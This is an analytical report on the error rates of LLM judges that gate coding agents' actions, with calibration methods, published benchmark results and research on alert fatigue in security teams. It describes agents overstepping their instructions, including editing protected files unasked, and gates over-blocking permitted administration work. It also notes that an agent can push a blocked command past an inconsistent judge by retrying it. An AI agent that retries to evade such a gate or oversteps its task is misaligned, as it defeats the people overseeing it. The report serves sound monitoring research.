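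When a general-purpose model is given only a prompt, nobody knows which base rate its scores reflect. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested a method that estimates the new base rate from unlabelled cases. In simulations, the estimates became less accurate as calibration worsened, but using them was still much better than making no correction. The method cannot correct a probability of exactly zero.

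### Recalibrating the scores

A company can also collect labelled cases and use them to learn how to convert raw scores into better probabilities. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every score by one number, the temperature. Hu found that this reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B needed a temperature of 9.0, which turns a score of 0.95 into 0.58.

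However, temperature scaling cannot correct for rare attacks. It moves scores towards 0.5 but never across it, so no temperature can turn 0.95 into 0.19%. Platt scaling can, because it has a second parameter:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(A × f + B))

Here f is the raw score, and A and B are numbers chosen to fit the labelled cases. If f is the log-odds of the judge's score, B increases by about 9.2 when the share of harmful cases drops from half, as in a balanced benchmark, to 1 in 10,000.

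Isotonic regression makes fewer assumptions than Platt scaling about the shape of the correction. It fits a series of steps that can rise or stay level as the raw score increases but never fall, and this flexibility requires more data. According to scikit-learn's documentation, isotonic regression is recommended when there are more than about 1,000 labelled cases. Platt scaling is more suitable for small samples, but it can work poorly when one class is much rarer than the other. For either method, the labelled cases should be separate from those used to train the judge.

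A thousand labeled cases are of little use for calibration if none of them is an attack. If 1 in 10,000 operations is an attack, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. With no attacks in the sample, isotonic regression assigns every score a zero probability of attack. To expect ten attacks, the company would have to label about 100,000 operations, a full day's volume in the earlier example.

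Staging attacks would provide more harmful cases, and the company could then use the odds formula to correct for their artificial frequency. But the results would be reliable only if real attackers behaved like the people staging the attacks. A correction fitted on one task may also fail on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier research on LLM judges' confidence had not tested for this. In *UniGuard* (2026), a guard trained without a special calibration step had unstable scores when it switched to judging agents' actions. With a threshold tuned on other data, it would have sent most cases to a person or a stronger model.

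### Thresholds that limit false alarms

A company that only wants to limit false alarms does not need accurate probabilities. Conformal methods set the threshold by comparing a new score with the scores of past harmless cases. For a new operation, they calculate

p = (1 + number of past harmless cases with an equal or higher score) / (1 + number of past harmless cases)

and flag the operation if p is at most the target false-positive rate. With 999 past cases and a target of 1%, the judge flags an operation only if at most nine of the past cases scored as high. On average, this keeps the false-positive rate at or below the target, provided that new harmless cases resemble the old ones. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested the method on LLMs that screen emails for phishing, with a target of 1%. Conventional calibration methods missed the target by 1.2 percentage points on average and exceeded it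 by as much as 3.0 points, while the conformal threshold stayed within it.

This method needs only harmless examples, which are plentiful. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how many are necessary for a stronger guarantee that holds for the particular threshold chosen. Suppose a company sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. If the true false-positive rate were above α, the probability that none of the m cases scored above the threshold would be less than (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep the risk of such a mistake at or below δ, the company needs

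m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Showing with 95% confidence that a judge's false-positive rate is below 5% takes 59 independent harmless cases with no false alarms. Showing that it is below 0.4% takes about 750. In the earlier example, half of the flags would be real at a false-positive rate of 0.009%, and showing that the rate is below that takes about 33,300.

The harmless cases used to set a threshold must be independent, so 1,000 commands from one administrator's script do not count as 1,000 cases. They must also match later use. On AgentDojo, Gao tested detectors that predict an agent's behaviour from its internal activity or from the visible record. Thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0%, even though there were enough harmless cases to set them. In another test, which had only 23 independent harmless cases, no threshold met the requirements, so the system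 set none.

A guaranteed false-positive rate does not guarantee good recall. One of Gao's detectors ranked harmful attempts above harmless ones 92% of the time, but when its threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt. Measuring recall requires known attacks, which are scarce, and a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If a judge catches nine of ten known attacks, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

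### Estimating how many attacks there were

A company may want to know how many attacks occurred in total, including those the judge missed. The number of flags is a poor guide because most are false. The Rogan-Gladen estimate, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for LLM judges, corrects the number using the judge's error rates. With b, r and f as in the precision formula, the share of operations that a judge flags is

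flag rate = b × r + (1 − b) × f

Solving for the base rate b gives

b = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

The earlier judge raised about 409 flags on 100,000 operations, so the estimated attack rate is (0.00409 − 0.00400) / 0.896, or 0.0001. This corresponds to 10 attacks, which is the correct number.

If the company believed the false-positive rate was 0.41%, an error of only 0.01 percentage points, it would expect 410 false alarms, more than the total number of flags, and would estimate about −1 attack. If it believed the rate was 0.39%, it would estimate 21. The company would have to label about 1.5 million independent harmless operations to measure a rate of 0.4% to within 0.01 points with 95% confidence. Anthropic's sample of 10,000 tool calls, with about 40 false alarms at a 0.4% rate, would leave a margin of roughly 0.1 points either way, which could move the estimate from less than zero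 to about 120 attacks.

Chance adds error even if the company knows the false-positive rate exactly. If false alarms are independent, their number varies by about 20 from day to day, more than the 9 flags that real attacks cause. Averaging over many days reduces this variation but does not correct an error in the assumed false-positive rate.

Researchers who use the estimate commonly set negative results to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did so when GPT-5.4 classified pairs of comments from scientific reviews as similar or not. The model had wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, so the correction was valid only when the model called at least 3.2% of pairs similar. A negative result set to zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. In an extreme case described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch from a working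 transaction system, and no correction could recover the number of defects it had missed.

The estimate is much more useful for common behaviour. If 1% of operations were unauthorised, the same error of 0.01 percentage points would change the estimate only from 1% to 0.99%. As long as the judge's error rates stay the same, the estimate could therefore help a company track how often its agents exceed their instructions, but not how often intruders attack.

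### Whether repeated verdicts agree

All these methods assume that a judge treats the same case roughly the same way each time. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested this while comparing LLM judges with an enforcement system outside the model. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 actions five times at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model choose the most likely next token every time. Some actions were legitimate, while others were dangerous or were attempts to evade controls.

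Repeated verdicts on the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. These percentages correspond to 73 and 107 of the 150 cases, so they are probably the share of cases in which all five verdicts matched. That standard is demanding, because a judge that gave its usual verdict 87% of the time on each case would give it five times in a row in only about half of them.

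This small study by one independent researcher used models that their developers host and can change without notice. The judges could answer "ask" as well as "allow" or "refuse", which gave them more ways to disagree. Some of the disagreement may also come from the 85 responses that contained no readable verdict. Hu found much less variation in open models, whose error rates differed by about one percentage point or less between runs. But two of those models were sensitive to the order of the answer options. In four of the tests, swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" switched them between mainly raising false alarms and mainly missing harmful items.

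Before setting a threshold, a company should run the judge several times on the company's own operations and measure how much the scores vary. Inconsistent verdicts can also let an agent get a blocked command through by retrying it. If a judge blocks a hostile command 90% of the time and its verdicts are independent, an agent that submits the command three times has a 27% chance of getting it through.

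## Measured false-alarm rates of permission gates for coding agents

Published false-alarm rates for Anthropic's auto mode range from 0.4% to more than 40%. The tests differed in what they counted, the kinds of work they included and the standard for what was permitted. The highest rates come from tests that consist largely of privileged operations, such as restarting production services and administering Linux machines, so these rates are probably closer to an administrator's experience than the 0.4% average.

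### How auto mode decides

Fixed rules decide many tool calls before they reach the judge. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, rules that forbid an action or require a prompt apply first. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder then run without going to the judge.

Users can add permanent permissions, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as a rule that allows every Python command. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands, and many of these rules were that broad. When these users switch to auto mode, the judge may therefore block commands that used to run freely.

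Everything else goes to the judge, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Most privileged operations are in this group. The judge checks whether a block rule matches the action, whether an exception applies, and whether the user's request covers it. Some of the more than twenty block rules describe everyday administration, such as turning off logging, adding a scheduled job, deploying to production and changing shared resources. The built-in exceptions are narrow, such as one that lets the agent install packages the project already lists.

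The judge makes up to two passes. In the first, it answers yes or no, in a single token, on whether to flag the action, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, a second pass reads the same input with an instruction to reason carefully, and only this pass can block the action. A false alarm therefore requires both passes to be wrong about the same action.

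The agent receives the reason for each refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the program normally hands control to a person, but in an unattended session it stops. A few false alarms could end an overnight patching job halfway through.

### Anthropic's March 2026 results

Anthropic tested each pass on its employees' tool calls, on real cases in which agents had overstepped, and on invented attempts to send data outside the company.

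| Test set | Measure | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real oversteps | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented data leaks | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes about 95% of the first pass's false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the oversteps that the first pass caught. A block by the complete gate is therefore much better evidence of an overstep than a flag from the first pass. The block multiplies the odds of an overstep by about 200, compared with about 11 for the flag (r/f, or 0.934/0.085).

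The second pass also makes the limits on refusals workable. If false alarms came at a steady rate, a session of harmless work would reach twenty refusals after about 235 judged calls with the first pass alone, and after about 5,000 with both. Three false alarms in a row would almost never happen by chance, since 0.004³ is about 1 in 16 million. A legitimate task that reaches the limit of three in a row has almost certainly triggered the same misunderstanding each time.

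### Changes by late 2026

Auto mode's gate now judges a much wider range of people and work than the March sample of employees' calls covered. The mode began as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and became available to all users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default on several plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), release 2.1.283 made it the starting mode on every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. In October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow.

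The judge has also changed since March, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The version that Yang and colleagues tested in their comparison of three coding agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the judge with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave it more facts about code repositories and new rules about where data may go. Its miss rate across Apollo's test sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks Apollo had withheld, the improved judge caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

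The judge should now never approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even when a user asks for them. An employee who has permission to send source code to an outside auditor must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The employee would see the block as a false alarm, and a clearer request would not prevent it.

Anthropic's August announcement gives no new false-positive rate, and its comparison with 1,053 paid testers measured only misses. The 0.4% figure therefore applies to an older model with fewer rules. The added rules could have raised the rate since then, though the added facts about a repository could have lowered it by clearing up misunderstandings.

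### Ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on requests with an unclear target or scope. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests about cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, deleting stored files and deleting branches. Some name a single job, while others only mention that a stale job "could use attention". Half of the requests concern production or other high-impact environments. An answer key lists the targets the agent may change, which sit beside similar targets it must leave alone.

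The agent attempted 253 changes. The judge evaluated 160 of them, because the rest were file edits that the fixed rules allow. It blocked 22 of the 69 harmless changes it evaluated, a false-positive rate of 31.9%. This rate fell to 19.8% when Ji and colleagues also counted the edits that the judge did not evaluate. The judge allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised changes it evaluated.

The false alarms were concentrated in the most sensitive work.

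| Harmless changes, including unjudged edits | Blocked | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low-impact environments | 6 of 65 | 9.2% |
| High-impact environments | 16 of 46 | 34.8% |
| Job cancellations | 6 of 57 | 11% |
| Service restarts | 13 of 40 | 33% |

Auto mode often blocked restarts of production services that the user was entitled to restart. The agent then tried again, and each blocked attempt counted as another false alarm, so there were fewer than 13 separate misunderstandings. If the judge blocked each harmless attempt independently with a probability of 31.9%, about 1 in 30 harmless operations would be blocked three times in a row and passed to a person. Repeated blocks of the same operation are probably not independent, so the true share could be much higher.

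Ji and colleagues designed the benchmark as a stress test and warn against using its rates to predict performance on everyday work. They do not treat their result as contradicting Anthropic's.

### Whole runs of administration and software work

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tests auto mode's judge on clearer tasks but counts whole runs, so one blocked action is enough to flag a run. The test, a comparison for the paper's own rule-based policy engine, replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, one of system administration and one of software engineering on production-like systems. The agent had only an ordinary task in the harmless runs and an added harmful side task in the attack runs.

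The judge was tested first with its default rules and then with a written security policy, which included lists of the files and network addresses each task could use.

| | Default rules | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless administration runs flagged, of 218 | 77 (35.3%) | 32 (14.7%) |
| Harmless software runs flagged, of 1,372 | 78 (5.7%) | 23 (1.7%) |
| Administration attacks caught, of 199 | 173 (86.9%) | 164 (82.4%) |
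| Software attacks caught, of 145 | 142 (97.9%) | 143 (98.6%) |

The policy removed well over half of the false alarms, while overall recall fell from 91.6% to 89.2%. Under the default rules, most false alarms were blocks on file edits that the task description explicitly allowed, so missing information does not explain those errors.

A flag was much weaker evidence of an attack on administration work than on software work. With the default rules, a flag multiplied the odds of an attack by about 2.5 for an administration run and 17 for a software run. If 1 in 1,000 administration runs were an attack, about 1 in 400 flagged administration runs would be an attack with the default rules, and about 1 in 180 with the policy.

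The judge in this test was an open-source version of auto mode running on Claude Sonnet 5, and Anthropic's product may behave differently. The agent also cannot respond to a refusal in a replay, whereas in the product it would usually try another approach. The 35.3% figure is therefore a better estimate of the share of runs with at least one interruption than of the share that fail.

The results also depend on the choice of runs. Sistla and colleagues kept only runs in which their engine could follow every action, which excluded those with database queries or background processes. Much privileged work involves one or the other. They also refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks until it no longer blocked too much harmless work, so a company's first draft of a policy would probably help less.

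### OpenAI's Auto-review and other gates

Auto-review is a permission gate for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits its file and network access, and a judge reviews only its requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. All but 720 stayed within the sandbox, and the judge approved 713 of the 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

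The nearest equivalent to a false-positive rate comes from a sample of requests that OpenAI's employees had approved in March 2026. Auto-review would have denied 0.9% of them. Denials made up 0.07% of all actions, including those that never left the sandbox. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic oversteps.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes limits similar to auto mode's. The agent's current turn ends after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. A user who thinks a denial is wrong can approve one retry of that exact action. The judge reviews the retry with the approval in its context, and can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

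Yang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between products. They tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks from AmPermBench and from AgentDojo's simulated banking and messaging environments.

| Actions blocked | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmPermBench, authorised | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| AmPermBench, unauthorised | 11 of 24 (46%) | 6 of 84 (7%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |
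| AgentDojo, authorised | 12% | 0.7% | 13% |

On AmPermBench, Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of authorised actions than of unauthorised ones. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the three gates, so there is no good evidence that blocking was related to authorisation on these tasks. Codex raised the fewest false alarms, but it also blocked few actions of either kind. Its false-alarm rate on AgentDojo's clearer tasks was 0.7%, close to OpenAI's own figure. Each gate judged only the actions its own agent proposed, so the comparison also reflects what the three agents tried to do.

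The newer auto mode had a false-positive rate of 37%, compared with 31.9% for the April version on AmPermBench. The difference does not show that auto mode got worse, because the two tests used different agents, which proposed different actions, and both samples were small.

Companies rarely publish error rates for their own permission gates. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, in which a small model approved about 90% of an agent's actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. The remaining 10% shows how many checks such a gate can leave for people, but it isn't a false-alarm rate, because the model was supposed to pass on sensitive actions whether or not they were harmful.

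### Calls, runs and denominators

Part of the gap between 0.4% and 35.3% comes from counting runs instead of calls. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless calls is 1 − 0.996ⁿ. Solving for n gives the run lengths at which Anthropic's rate would produce the rates for whole runs:

n = log(1 − 0.353) / log(0.996) ≈ 109

n = log(1 − 0.057) / log(0.996) ≈ 15

A judge with the same accuracy throughout could therefore produce all three figures if administration runs contained about 109 judged calls and software runs about 15. If false alarms cluster in certain runs, the runs would need to contain even more judged calls.

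Run length alone probably does not explain the difference in false alarms between administration and software runs, because administration runs would need about seven times as many judged calls. If runs of both kinds had 15 judged calls, the judge would wrongly block 2.9% of calls in administration runs and 0.4% in software runs. Administrators mostly change things outside any project folder, where the fixed rules exempt less and the block rules match more often. Longer runs and a higher false-alarm rate per call may both contribute.

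At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of one team's session transcripts included a refusal by auto mode, according to Vorwerck. The team did not sort the refusals into right and wrong ones. At a rate of 0.4% per call, false alarms alone would put a refusal in 10% of sessions with 26 judged calls each. Vorwerck presents the figure as evidence that the gate is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, and one Gusto engineer found its refusals sensible.

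The false-alarm rate also depends on whether the denominator includes calls that never reach the judge. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026), a dataset for studying false alarms, contains 4,000 tool calls from real Claude Code sessions. Under auto mode's rules, only 2,110 of them would reach a judge, and nearly all of those are shell commands. The other 1,890 are file reads and edits that the rules allow. If Anthropic's 10,000 calls had the same mixture and included the exempt ones, the 40 or so false alarms would have come from about 5,300 judged calls. The rate per judged call would be 0.76% instead of 0.4%, and the first pass would have flagged about 16% instead of 8.5%.

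According to the dataset's documentation, the monitor under study blocked about 1.2% of calls in the source data, and 2.2% of the calls whose records were too long to include. The documentation also includes a warning against treating a rate measured on the 4,000 calls as a gate's false-positive rate in real use. The sessions come from a small group of developers, and ten users account for two thirds of the calls eligible for selection.

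AmPermBench counts single actions, so run length cannot explain its high false-alarm rates. Unclear requests explain much of the problem. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the permitted scope written into each request, the live false-alarm rates fell to about 6% for Claude Code, 1% for Codex and zero for Qwen Code. The agents also proposed different actions in the reruns, so the drop was not due only to better decisions by the judges.

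### Who decides what was harmless

AmPermBench counts a refusal as a false alarm if its answer key permits the action. Claude Opus compared each action with the key, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues describe the key as a mechanical application of each request's wording, but some of its permissions are generous. For example, it lets the agent cancel a job that the user has only described as needing attention. The benchmark counts a refusal there as a false alarm, but the judge's designers may have wanted it, because Anthropic instructs the judge to treat "can we fix this?" as a question and not as an order.

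Sistla and colleagues counted a run as harmless if nobody had told the agent to do harm, even if the agent overstepped on its own initiative. Their own engine flagged 74 harmless runs, and in 50 of them the agent had edited, or tried to edit, protected files without being asked. They defend these flags as correct, although they count as false alarms under the benchmark's labels. Some of auto mode's 155 false alarms may be similar, but probably a minority, since most blocked edits that the task allowed.

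OpenAI's 0.9% figure treats the user's approval as the correct decision. Users approve nearly all permission prompts (97% in Claude Code), so an approval is weak evidence that an action was safe. A few of Auto-review's denials may have been better decisions than the users' approvals.

Anthropic does not explain how it established that the 10,000 calls in its sample were harmless. A few unnoticed oversteps among the calls that passed would barely change the false-positive rate, because the denominator would still be close to 10,000. Errors among the blocked calls would change it more. If 10 of the 40 blocks were justified, the rate would be 0.3% instead of 0.4%.

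### Small samples

The table gives the range of true rates that are compatible with each result at 95% confidence, assuming independent cases.

| Result | Count | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: harmless calls blocked | about 40 of 10,000 | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Anthropic: oversteps missed | 9 of 52 | 9% to 30% |
| Ji and colleagues: harmless actions blocked | 22 of 69 | 22% to 44% |
| Yang and colleagues: Claude Code, authorised actions blocked | 19 of 52 | 25% to 50% |
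| Sistla and colleagues: administration runs flagged | 77 of 218 | 29% to 42% |
| Sistla and colleagues: software runs flagged | 78 of 1,372 | 4.6% to 7.0% |

Sampling error therefore cannot explain the gap between Anthropic's false-positive rate and the others, or the gap between administration and software runs. But it leaves Anthropic's miss rate very uncertain, with a range from 1 overstep in 11 to nearly 1 in 3. The second pass certainly adds misses, since it can only release actions that the first pass has flagged, but how many it adds is much less certain.

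The first pass's 6.6% is probably an average over repeated tests, because 6.6% of 52 cases is not a whole number. Repeating tests matters because a judge can give different verdicts on the same action. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 unauthorised actions to Claude Code's judge three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Its false-alarm rate on authorised actions was 37% in the original runs and 42% when they resubmitted those actions.

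The true ranges are probably wider than the table suggests, because actions from the same session resemble each other. When Ji and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole requests instead of single actions, the range around their 34.8% figure for high-impact environments was 21% to 49%.

### Checking only what someone flagged

Anthropic's 52 oversteps come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so the set excludes any overstep that nobody noticed. If unnoticed oversteps are also harder for the judge to catch, the measured miss rate is too low. A larger sample chosen the same way would have the same bias.

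Suppose agents overstep 100 times and the gate would block 60 of these actions. People notice 55 of those 60, because they are obvious, but only 20 of the 40 it would miss. A test set built from the 75 noticed actions would give a miss rate of 27% (20 of 75) instead of the true 40%, an error statisticians call verification bias.

Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages do not show which mode has less harm across all sessions, because that also depends on how often each mode's sessions are flagged. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, sessions with detected harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode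 sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate.

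## What repeated false alarms do to the people who review them

The cost rule for answering alarms assumes that people check the last alarm of the day as carefully as the first. They may not. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and care that comes from handling many alarms, most of them false. Ndichu and colleagues define it by three quantities that a SOC could measure. One is the rate at which analysts mistake harmless alerts for attacks. The other two are

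uninvestigated rate = alerts on which nobody makes a decision / all alerts

loss of decision quality = Q(0) − Q(t)

where Q(t) is the share of alerts that an analyst classifies correctly after working for a time t. Fatigue sets in when at least one of the three exceeds what the SOC can tolerate. Q needs careful reading when attacks are rare. If 2% of alerts are real, an analyst who dismisses everything unread is right 98% of the time, so a SOC would also have to measure how many real attacks its analysts catch.

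### What analysts report

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners online and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their monitoring tools often produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from intrusion detection systems overwhelming.

The "99%" in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate from an interview. The analyst added that the team still had to look at every alert. One survey respondent said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was an actual threat, and another said 50 in 200, which would make 75% of the alerts false.

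Alahmadi and colleagues conclude from other interviews that most of the 99% were benign triggers rather than misreadings. An incident responder at a different company said that benign triggers usually make up most of the volume, and a manager at a third described a flood of accurate alerts about outdated Java software that customers had kept. The conclusion is plausible but rests on impressions, because nobody sorted the first analyst's alarms into types.

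Some interviewees had lost respect for tools that raise an alarm without giving a usable reason, and they trusted alarms more when their own team had written the rules. But analysts who monitor other companies' networks had a motive to pass doubtful alarms on to the customer. One engineer said that most analysts were afraid not to, so they raised a lot of alarms to be safe.

Alahmadi and colleagues report that the analysts interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) did not consider false positives a major problem. Analysts in the two studies may have used the term differently, since an analyst might not blame a detector for benign triggers. The studies had 18 and 21 interviews, so the disagreement could also come from who happened to take part.

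### What one SOC's records show

The best source for measured rates is Yang and colleagues' study of the SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They obtained 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 and sorted the 14.4 million from December 2020 onwards by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
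| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The share of alerts that are "real" depends heavily on whether failed attacks count. More than a quarter of the alerts came from hostile activity, nearly all of it scanning for weak points, but only 1,114, or 1 in 13,000, came from successful attacks. One compromised database server produced 1,101 of these, and two other attacks produced the remaining 13.

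The benign triggers include 2.7 million alerts set off by outside firms testing the centre's security and 1.4 million set off by partners' websites hosted on its machines. Another 2.6 million were failures of the monitoring tool's own logging rather than signs of suspicious activity. Without these and other purely informational alerts, benign triggers would make up about 30% of the total. But the researchers counted only clear cases, so some of the unknown alerts are probably benign triggers too.

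Sorting the alerts took a lot of manual work, even with two of the SOC's analysts helping, because many of the legitimate causes were undocumented. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up without documenting it.

Automatic blocking handled 45% of these alerts and left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If all nine had spent eight hours every day only on these alerts, they would have had about 19 seconds for each one. The records don't show how many alerts the analysts opened or how carefully they reviewed them, so the data measure workload rather than fatigue. They also cover only network alerts from one research centre, whose systems are unusually open to outside users.

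### Reviews and industry surveys

Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues reviewed the research on alert fatigue for *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025. They work at CSIRO, Australia's science agency, whose project page *CINTEL for Cybersecurity* describes the review as covering the causes of fatigue and the limits of current remedies. The page groups the remedies into automation, tools that help analysts, and closer collaboration between people and AI. It also says that analysts often ignore much of what automated systems show them, but gives no rate. A review can collect other people's measurements, but it adds no new measurement of how often analysts ignore alerts.

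Many figures on alert fatigue come from industry surveys. Chuvakin collects some of them in *Anton's Alert Fatigue* and calls much of the data "befuddling, conflicting and useless". One survey reported that 40% of SOC teams ignore alerts entirely, and another that teams ignore 62% of their alerts. Neither figure confirms the other, because one is a share of teams and the other is a share of alerts. Neither is a false-alarm rate, since an ignored alert may have been real.

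Some workload figures are calculations rather than measurements. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the company TandemTrace, calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each alert. That is 750 hours of work divided into eight-hour days. At 20 seconds per alert, it would need about three analysts. The result depends almost entirely on how much time each alert needs, which is the hard part to determine.

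### Distrust and response matching

In laboratory experiments, researchers can vary the share of alarms that are false and observe what people do. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) summarises several such experiments from outside computer security before reporting its own.

Frequent false alarms can make people distrust a detector, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In experiments by Gérard and Manzey, people who knew that an alarm system was unreliable second-guessed its alarms more often. In other experiments, such people also responded more slowly because they spent time checking. Distrust can therefore be sensible, as long as people have something to check the alarm against. When the system gave them too little information to check an alarm, they tended to either obey every alarm or ignore every alarm. A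 reviewer who sees a flagged role grant but cannot look up the change ticket is in much the same position.

People also tend to respond to alarms about as often as they think the alarms are right. When Bliss and other researchers told participants that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, participants responded to roughly that share of its alarms.

Matching seems reasonable but gives poor results. Suppose a share p of alarms is real and people respond to a share p of them, chosen at random. They are right when they answer a real alarm or ignore a false one, so

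share of correct decisions = p² + (1 − p)²

If 75% of alarms are real, reviewers who respond to a random 75% of them are right 62.5% of the time, whereas responding to every alarm would be right 75% of the time. This strategy does much worse when a miss is more harmful than a needless check. The example judge, which wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless operations, raises about 409 alarms a day, of which 9 are real. Reviewers who matched their response rate to its 2.2% precision would check about nine alarms a day and find a real one about every five days. If a miss does as much harm as 500 needless checks, the real alarms they ignored would do as much harm as about 4,400 needless checks a day, while checking every alarm would involve 400.

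Real reviewers would probably do better than that, because they can see what an alarm is about and don't have to choose at random. The experiments also used systems whose alarms were correct at least a quarter of the time, so it is uncertain whether matching continues when only 2% are correct.

### Missing what is rare

People may also miss attacks because attacks are rare, even if they have no opinion about the detector. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave each participant 300 emails to handle, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, when each participant received only three. They call this a "prevalence paradox" because people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automatic filters remove more of them.

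An LLM judge can make this better or worse, depending on which operations the person reviews. Someone who reviews only what the example judge flags sees 1 real attack in 45 alarms instead of 1 in 10,000 operations, which should help. But if the person's job is to approve operations that a judge has already passed, they see even fewer attacks than they would without the judge.

Practice may be part of the explanation. Layman and Roden describe an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which people trained on simulated alerts and then judged a new set, 32% of which were real. People whose training alerts were 52% real caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than people whose training alerts were 12% real. They seem to have learned to recognize attacks better, since a greater willingness to suspect an attack would, by itself, have raised their false alarms too.

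### A test with 50% and 86% false alarms

Layman and Roden tested whether false alarms have these effects in security work. They recruited 52 people, mainly through computing courses and mailing lists at a US university, to play junior analysts. Each alarm concerned an account that had logged in from two cities within a short time, such as from Seattle and Moscow in less than two hours. Participants decided whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst. They had a guide with typical travel times and advice on innocent explanations, such as a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another city.

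One group judged 25 real and 25 false alarms. The other judged 7 real and 43 false ones, so 86% of its alarms were false. Nobody told the participants how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Real alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalated alarms that were real, median | 80% | 33% |
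| All decisions correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 min | 18.8 min |

The mean share of real alarms escalated was nine points lower in the 86% group. The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not rule out an effect, because the groups had only 25 and 26 people after one exclusion.

Most of the fall in precision that Layman and Roden stress follows from the mixture of alarms. Suppose someone escalates 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones. With 25 of each, they make 20 real and 5 false escalations, for a precision of 80%. With 7 real and 43 false alarms, the same judgement gives 5.6 real and 8.6 false escalations, for a precision of 39%. The 86% group's median precision was 33% and its mean 42%, so its members need not have judged any single alarm differently. Their overall accuracy was also nearly the same as the other group's. Layman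 and Roden suggest that the 86% group became more inclined to escalate, and one participant admitted to escalating more alarms than seemed necessary "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

The group whose alarms were 86% false took about 40% longer to review the same number of alarms. Its members may have distrusted the alarms and checked them more thoroughly, or seen too few real ones to recognise them quickly. False alarms may also take longer to judge, a possibility the analysis did not test.

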